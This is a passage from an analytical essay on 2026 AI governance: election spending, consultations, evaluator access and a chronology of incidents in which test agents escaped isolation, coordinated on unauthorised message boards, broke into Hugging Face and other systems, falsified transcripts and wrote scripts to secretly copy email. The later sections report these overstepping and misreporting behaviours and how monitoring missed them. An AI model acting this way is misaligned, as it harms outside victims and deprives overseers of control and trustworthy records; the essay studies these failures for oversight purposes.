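The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June he lost a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

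The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may have hurt the cause less than the candidate. But Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thought that Leading the Future also wanted to "intimidate" legislators into leaving AI safety alone, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she was right, the campaign's main effect would be to deter legislators in other states from introducing bills, which no spending record would show.

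OpenAI employees also objected to it so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In November, Leading the Future could still point to a better record than Public First.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
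|---|---|---|
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected when NDTV Profit counted | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

This mostly reflects which candidates it chose to support. Sledge found shortly before polling day that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Suppose, with invented odds, that 43 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other five had a 20 per cent chance. Then about 42 would have won if it had spent nothing (43 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.2 = 41.9). A committee can therefore achieve an 85 per cent success rate without changing any result.

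The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive general election lost. Two committees linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans easily.

Public First also had losses. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost in November. Its successes included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that Public First spent $600,000 opposing Rutinel's opponent and passed $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

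None of this isolates the effect of AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, and many of the losing candidates backed by AI committees were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to data centres helped Democrats in important races, which would mean AI also contributed to the national swing.

The advertisements gave voters little chance to decide between the two policies. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", the movement around President Trump. Another advertisement recommended a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins because of such an advertisement has no mandate on AI, but may still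 give the donor access.

A politician may also disagree with a donor who backs him. McAdams now wants federal guardrails. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state regulation that its funders oppose.

Voters are worried about AI, but not only about catastrophe. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Concern about electricity bills can explain those votes even if voters don't fear extinction. Like the foreign exporters who lobbied against American tariffs, opponents of data centres could help others without meaning to, by slowing AI development. Their opposition could also just lead developers to build in the next county.

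### Who gets heard in consultations

Elections decide who holds office. To influence a particular rule, a watchdog has to reach the officials who write it, often through written comments.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments on 40 AI-related consultations run by ten American federal agencies in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They started with 13,698 comments and removed mass mailings, unreadable files and very short comments (most of them from individuals). They then used a computer model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments, and checked its output against comments they had marked by hand.

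They expected that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Companies submitted the most comments, 709, but cited relatively little. A company's comment of typical length contained about four citations, while comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many. University commenters cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

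Regulators of AI therefore receive plenty of evidence from outside the industry, but they may not act on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Counting citations also leaves out the evidence that matters most for catastrophic risk, which is how unreleased models behave. That evidence isn't in any journal, so a developer that sends no references can know more about its model than a university that sends fifty. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including through meetings and lobbyists that ordinary commenters can't afford.

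In Aaronson and Moreno (2025), *Lost in Translation*, the question was whether governments listened. They compared consultations in three countries.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Publishing powerful models openly | National AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for | 5 weeks in 2024 | 9 days in 2024 | 9 weeks in 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
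| Per million inhabitants | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published submissions) |

Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments informed and consulted people but that none was "responsive". Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The American agency referred to the comments but did not explain how they had affected its report. The judgment is harsh on Australia, which published what it had heard, matched concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary group of experts. The judgment also relies largely on what governments wrote down, so officials who changed their minds privately would look unresponsive.

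The American consultation is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because it covered model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so a mistake could be permanent. The agency asked 9 main questions with 52 parts, which few people answered in full. A third of the individuals who replied were anonymous, and these strongly favoured openness, so wider public participation did not bring more support for caution in this case. The anonymous respondents may be right, since openness also lets independent researchers study a model.

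### Evaluators who need permission

Even a watchdog that has money and is listened to needs to know what a new AI model can do. METR, an American non-profit, measures how capable and how controllable AI systems are. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its American counterpart, do similar work inside government.

No law entitles METR to see a model before release. The British institute also relies on cooperation, and the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier models that would change this. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, began testing under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI lobbied the department, among other bodies, in the quarter when its lobbying covered cybersecurity tests of frontier models.

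Dependence on developers for access can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. If developers renewed access for all five evaluators who tend to write mild reports but only two of the five who tend to write severe ones, the next round of reports would be mostly mild, although nobody had changed their opinion. Walker suspected the same of government agencies that fund advocacy groups. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing the terms of its access and disclosing when a company refuses access.

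In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators working inside a company during training could learn of a danger months earlier than those who receive only the finished model. But they might still be loyal to the company if it chose them, paid them and decided what they could publish. A company can also withdraw a promise that no law requires it to keep.

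In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the same dangerous technology may end up in worse hands.

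But the condition works badly if every developer adopts it. Only a company well ahead of the others would have to pause, so such pledges would restrain nobody in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. The change was also a clearer test of loyalty than the offices for future generations usually faced, because safety conflicted with the company's commercial interest. Anthropic kept funding calls for regulation but gave up the promise that might have hurt its business most.

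Employees are harder to ignore than outside critics, since a company that loses its best researchers loses much of its value. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The pledges on embedded evaluators followed two months later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused them. The cancellation of Brockman's donation is more direct evidence of employees' influence, because it followed protests by OpenAI staff.

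*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. It found that employees and professional groups, unlike most complainants, often acted before any immediate harm. In one case it cites, a protest by Google employees halted the company's work on Project Maven, an AI contract with the American military. Staff can act this early because they know what their employer is building. But they also depend on that employer for their pay, and often hold shares that would lose value if development slowed.

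### Whether catastrophe gets too much attention

Some critics think the interest in reducing catastrophic AI risk has too many watchdogs. They say talk of extinction draws money and legislators' time away from people AI is already harming, such as those who lose benefits because of a faulty algorithm. Public First's budget partly supports this view, since nobody gave $40 million to a network for people whose benefits were wrongly calculated.

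The critics also suspect that warnings about catastrophe suit the industry. A company that describes its product as dangerously powerful is also advertising it. If safety becomes a technical matter that only developers understand, governments may leave its regulation to those developers. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge, which found that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

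People who have already been harmed do have defenders, however. In the cases that Pi and colleagues collected, injured people complained and sued, and public-interest groups, unions and regulators joined in. British students forced their government to abandon an algorithm that had set their school grades. The successes in these cases were often partial or temporary, and the researchers chose well-documented cases, so people who suffered in silence are missing from the sample. Pi and colleagues found that campaigns depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and whether someone could trace it to a particular system, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet meets neither condition.

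The evidence for crowding out is weaker than the evidence that both interests are poorly protected. The election that brought Public First's candidates to Congress also included many local votes against data centres. Anthropic lobbied on children's safety online and household electricity costs as well as export controls. Many safeguards would serve both interests. For example, a law that makes companies report serious incidents helps people whom a model has already harmed and may reveal a larger danger. The two interests compete when a legislature has time for only one bill, and then the critics' worry is reasonable.

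### Who could stop a dangerous project

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Under the accord, a board could stop a dangerous project at its own company, but an outside auditor who found the same danger could only tell the people paying for the audit, or resign.

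State laws have more force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It mainly requires developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents, and penalizes those that don't. It doesn't require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. A penalty may persuade a company to be careful, but it comes after the violation, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

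Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California passed its own auditing laws in 2026. Compulsory audits fix one weakness of the accord, because a developer can't cancel them when the findings become awkward. But an auditor only examines and reports. Someone else, such as an attorney general or a judge, has to issue an order based on the report before the company finishes the project.

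Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events in a different field in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states and interviewed members of North Carolina's AI council about the state's use of AI in its own services. Rules that helped the state see which systems it was running were already in force, while protections that would let a person challenge a decision and get it corrected were still only advice. Their framework draws on Lindblom to explain why correction comes in stages. Correction in stages is tolerable when a benefit is wrongly refused, because the state can pay it later.

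The federal government has shown that it can hold back a product until its developer makes it safer. Baeza Garcia's article relays a report that the United States lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, after the company added more safeguards. But export controls only decide who may use a model abroad, so they don't stop a company from training it or using it in its own offices. The European Commission can remove a model from the European market, but that power has much the same limitation.

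Congress could create a stronger power, but the Senate's rules make that difficult. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes there. The same rules also protect the safety camp's gains. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, which grew from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and Gaikwad and colleagues note that Congress has not done so. American policy's tendency to stay as it is therefore helps both sides, since it leaves New York's disclosure rules in place and the country without a federal body that could halt a training run.

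A central regulator with that authority would not automatically do better than the present mixture. It would still depend on developers for information, and it might be slow or too friendly with the industry. What it would add is easiest to see by splitting prevention into steps. Suppose that a developer's staff notice nine dangers in ten, that someone outside the company hears about seven in ten of those, and that an outsider who hears can stop the project in time in three cases out of ten. Outsiders then stop

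0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 19 per cent

of the dangers. If audits and embedded evaluators ensured that outsiders heard about every danger the staff noticed, the figure would rise to 27 per cent. If outsiders heard no more than before but could act in time twice as often, it would rise to 38 per cent. The numbers are made up, and the steps affect one another, since an official who can halt a project is more likely to be lied to. But most of the American measures of 2026 work on the second step.

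## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about early warning

During 2026, AI agents from several developers got into computer systems they had no permission to use. The dates of these incidents let us check how soon anyone noticed, whom they told and what happened next. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts, and outside researchers examined some of the evidence.

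### Warnings before the July attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards in its public products and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this isolation failed. Agents got online, exchanged messages and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to pass the test. Most of the tasks they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. An experimental model that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage.

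OpenAI lists several earlier signs in its technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back online the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

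OpenAI staff had therefore seen the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, and had investigated an alert about it two weeks before. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost track of its own warning before Three Mile Island in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as describing signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

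A law requiring companies to report serious incidents might not have helped in June, because the people who investigated the alert did not think it was serious. A duty to tell every affected outsider could have done more. On 26 May, in a separate experiment, agents used other people's login details to create a page on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack. Still, if OpenAI's staff had noticed it and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks' notice that OpenAI's agents could reach its site.

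### How the victim and the developer compared notes

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and its staff removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had told the police but did not know whose AI model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

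OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal network, where they set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating, staff found login details for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own records. On 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

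The incident is a strong example of Lindblom's mutual adjustment. Hugging Face and OpenAI were each protecting themselves, neither understood the whole attack, and they identified its source by comparing what they knew. But Hugging Face could defend only its own servers, and only OpenAI could switch off the model. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of it until 25 July, two weeks after the break-in.

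Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an openly available model on the company's own computers and used it to process more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A hospital or small charity would probably have had neither the computers nor the people to do this.

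OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated or responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June, though that account is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company.

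### Who noticed the other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six runs, the earliest in April, the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. It began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

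Anthropic had kept the records for months and needed two days to find the incidents once it looked. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them, since only one run in 23,501 involved a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six break-ins. They would have had to read about 15,400 to have an even chance.

Another case took longer to become public. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had created to exchange messages. Outside researchers found that the activity had stopped abruptly after people apparently connected with OpenAI visited the site, and concluded that OpenAI had probably found out and shut the agents down. The public learned about it only in September, from the researchers. OpenAI said it had historically treated such misbehaviour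 as a research question to discuss in publications, not as a security incident, according to SiliconANGLE. If the company did stop the agents, the incident shows that a developer can deal with a problem quickly and still not warn anyone else.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed in August that its agents had left a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed that an incident had occurred during a test in May.

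In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests on the live internet, and in 10 of them agents took unauthorised actions. In one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a software project, but the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it. The institute reported the results on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was involved, without its cyber safeguards and with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it.

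These 10 cases make up 8 per cent of the institute's runs, while Anthropic's cases make up 0.004 per cent of its runs. The institute counted any unauthorised action, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins during tests that were supposed to be offline, so the two figures can't be used to compare how dangerous the models are. The institute's cases do show that a government body can create the danger it is studying.

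The table counts each delay from the first day of the incident to its first public disclosure.

| Incident | Date of event (2026) | First to notice | Disclosed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest | Anthropic halts cyber tests |
| Google test | May | Unclear; the press reported it first | September | 3–5 months | Google confirms it |
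| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | By June | The wiki's moderators | September, by researchers | 2–3 months | OpenAI plans disclosure rules |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days | OpenAI shuts down the model |
| UK institute's tests | Late July | The institute and a volunteer | 4 August | Up to 2 weeks | Anthropic begins an analysis |
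| Meta test | By August | Unclear | August, by Meta | Unclear | Meta publishes the case |
| OpenAI agent gets online during training | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | 5 days | OpenAI pauses training |
| Agents in an outside experiment probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI | 16 November | 27 days | Epoch AI investigates |

Trajectory Labs, a research company, ran the October experiment, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, noticed the agents' activity on its site.

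The delays look shorter after July, and companies were certainly searching harder for incidents. But the delays would seem to shrink even if nobody had improved, because recent incidents can appear in a table compiled in 2026 only if somebody disclosed them quickly. An October incident that takes as long to emerge as Anthropic's earliest case would not become public until January or February 2027.

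### Victims, reporters and a volunteer

Much of the watching was a by-product of other work. Hugging Face was guarding its servers, the wiki's moderators were removing clutter, and the volunteer was deciding whether a contribution was good enough to accept. They resemble Lindblom's shoppers, who check the price of lettuce. A maintainer who rejects bad code to protect a project also protects everyone who would have installed it.

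But these watchdogs knew only about what reached them. A moderator who deletes a strange page may not know that an AI company is responsible, or that similar agents are active elsewhere. Reporters can publicise an incident only if someone tells them about it or they find a trace of it. The press report made Google confirm its incident, but only about four months after the test.

The volunteer's success is also a weak basis for a safety system. Someone who checks contributions in the evening can handle a few bad ones, but agents can submit far more than a person can read, and missing one may be enough to cause harm. Automated checks help with the volume, but they can be too slow. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software library's security system removed a harmful package after about an hour, but the package had already run on 15 real computers.

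Many of the victims did not notice the attacks. The two victims Anthropic could reach learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, and the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI. A victim that hasn't noticed an attack can't use its freedom to complain or organise until someone tells it.

### What companies and governments did next

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs. According to its August account, it also paused some riskier training for several weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

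On 20 September, just over three weeks after that restart, an OpenAI agent bypassed the internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The safeguards added over the summer had not prevented another escape, but OpenAI detected this one itself and stopped the training run, a clear improvement on its response to the June alert.

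OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed. Deliberately looking for errors before they cause harm is one of the strategies Morone and Woodhouse recommended.

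OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and when it was safe to resume. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood had published a pilot review from earlier in the year that identified several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

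OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product to prevent harm instead of repairing the harm afterwards. The cancellation protects the public from the risks of releasing the model, but it doesn't prevent harm from models used inside the company. The model that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was never due for release.

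Two federal inquiries began, but neither was an early warning. Senator Josh Hawley opened one in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The Commission can legally demand documents, so it could check the accounts that companies chose to publish.

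According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone without permission to receive it. The agent never ran them, and nobody was harmed. Publishing near misses is useful because other developers can look for the same behaviour before it causes damage. OpenAI was also planning a framework for deciding what to disclose, but Abdullahi points out in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that companies have considerable freedom over what they make public until there are clearer standards.

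### Self-correction or good fortune

Someone who accepts Lindblom's argument can make a persuasive case from the events of 2026. Nobody coordinated the response, yet one company's disclosure led another to search its records within two days. Companies, researchers and reporters revealed more cases. Developers paused training, cancelled a release and repaired their systems, and Australia began drafting a law. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour, so the tests were more dangerous than ordinary use. The harm was limited, and the developers are now better prepared than they were in May.

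The same events also give reasons for concern. Hugging Face could cancel stolen login details and rebuild its servers, but neither step would have helped if the agents had caused deaths. Much of the correction also depended on the developers being willing to admit what they had found, and the German wiki case shows that OpenAI did not always tell the public.

Luck also helped, though its role is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI learned of the attack because its agents set off an alert on its own network. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face on 13 July, OpenAI might have kept using the model for longer. Hugging Face already had traces that pointed to OpenAI, so it would probably have identified the source eventually, but it is unclear how many more days that would have taken and what the agents would have done in the meantime.

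The first account accurately describes what happened. It is much less reliable as a prediction of what would happen in a catastrophe, because the steps it relies on all took place after the damage. No watchdog prevented the attack on Hugging Face in May, June or early July, although staff had the necessary evidence. The September pause and the cancelled release are better evidence of prevention, and both came from inside one company.

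A central regulator might not have done better in June, because it would have depended on reports from the same on-call staff. If it had required reports of every oddity, it might have received too many to read. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. A regulator would have had a clearer advantage later, because it could have told other developers to search their records and could have checked OpenAI's repairs before training resumed.

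### Incidents that nobody has found

The table has eight rows, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* adds that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months. The Hugging Face attack was the most severe incident OpenAI had found so far, but a more severe one may have gone undetected.

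The records are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company that searches its transcripts for misbehaviour therefore relies partly on evidence that the misbehaving agents could alter.

Outsiders could estimate how much a company has missed if it published one further number, which is how many victims had already noticed an incident for themselves. Suppose victims independently noticed 20 incidents, and the company's review found 15 of those 20. The review then seems to catch about three-quarters of incidents. If it has found 120 altogether, the estimated total is

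120 ÷ 0.75 = 160.

The company and the victims would between them know of 125 incidents, which leaves about 35 that nobody has noticed. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the company is no more likely to find the incidents victims notice than the ones they don't. In practice, a conspicuous attack is easier for both to spot, so the number of missed incidents would probably be higher than 35.

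Even a complete list of recoverable incidents would be weak evidence about the risk of unrecoverable ones. Suppose that one incident in a thousand is unrecoverable. The chance that the first 100 are all recoverable is still about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰), but the chance of at least one unrecoverable incident in 1,000 is 63 per cent. With a record of 100 incidents, all recoverable, we couldn't rule out at the conventional 95 per cent level that about 3 in every 100 are unrecoverable.

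This calculation is generous because it assumes that later incidents resemble earlier ones. More capable agents may cause different kinds of harm, and developers may give them access to more important systems. According to Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that the losses of control so far had happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

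The incidents are more useful for showing how often particular safeguards fail. Engineers use such rates to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. If isolation fails in one test in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 10, an agent should escape unnoticed in about one test in 1,000, but only if the two safeguards fail independently. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood reported in October could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If an agent that gets past isolation can also disable monitoring, the rate is closer to one in 100.
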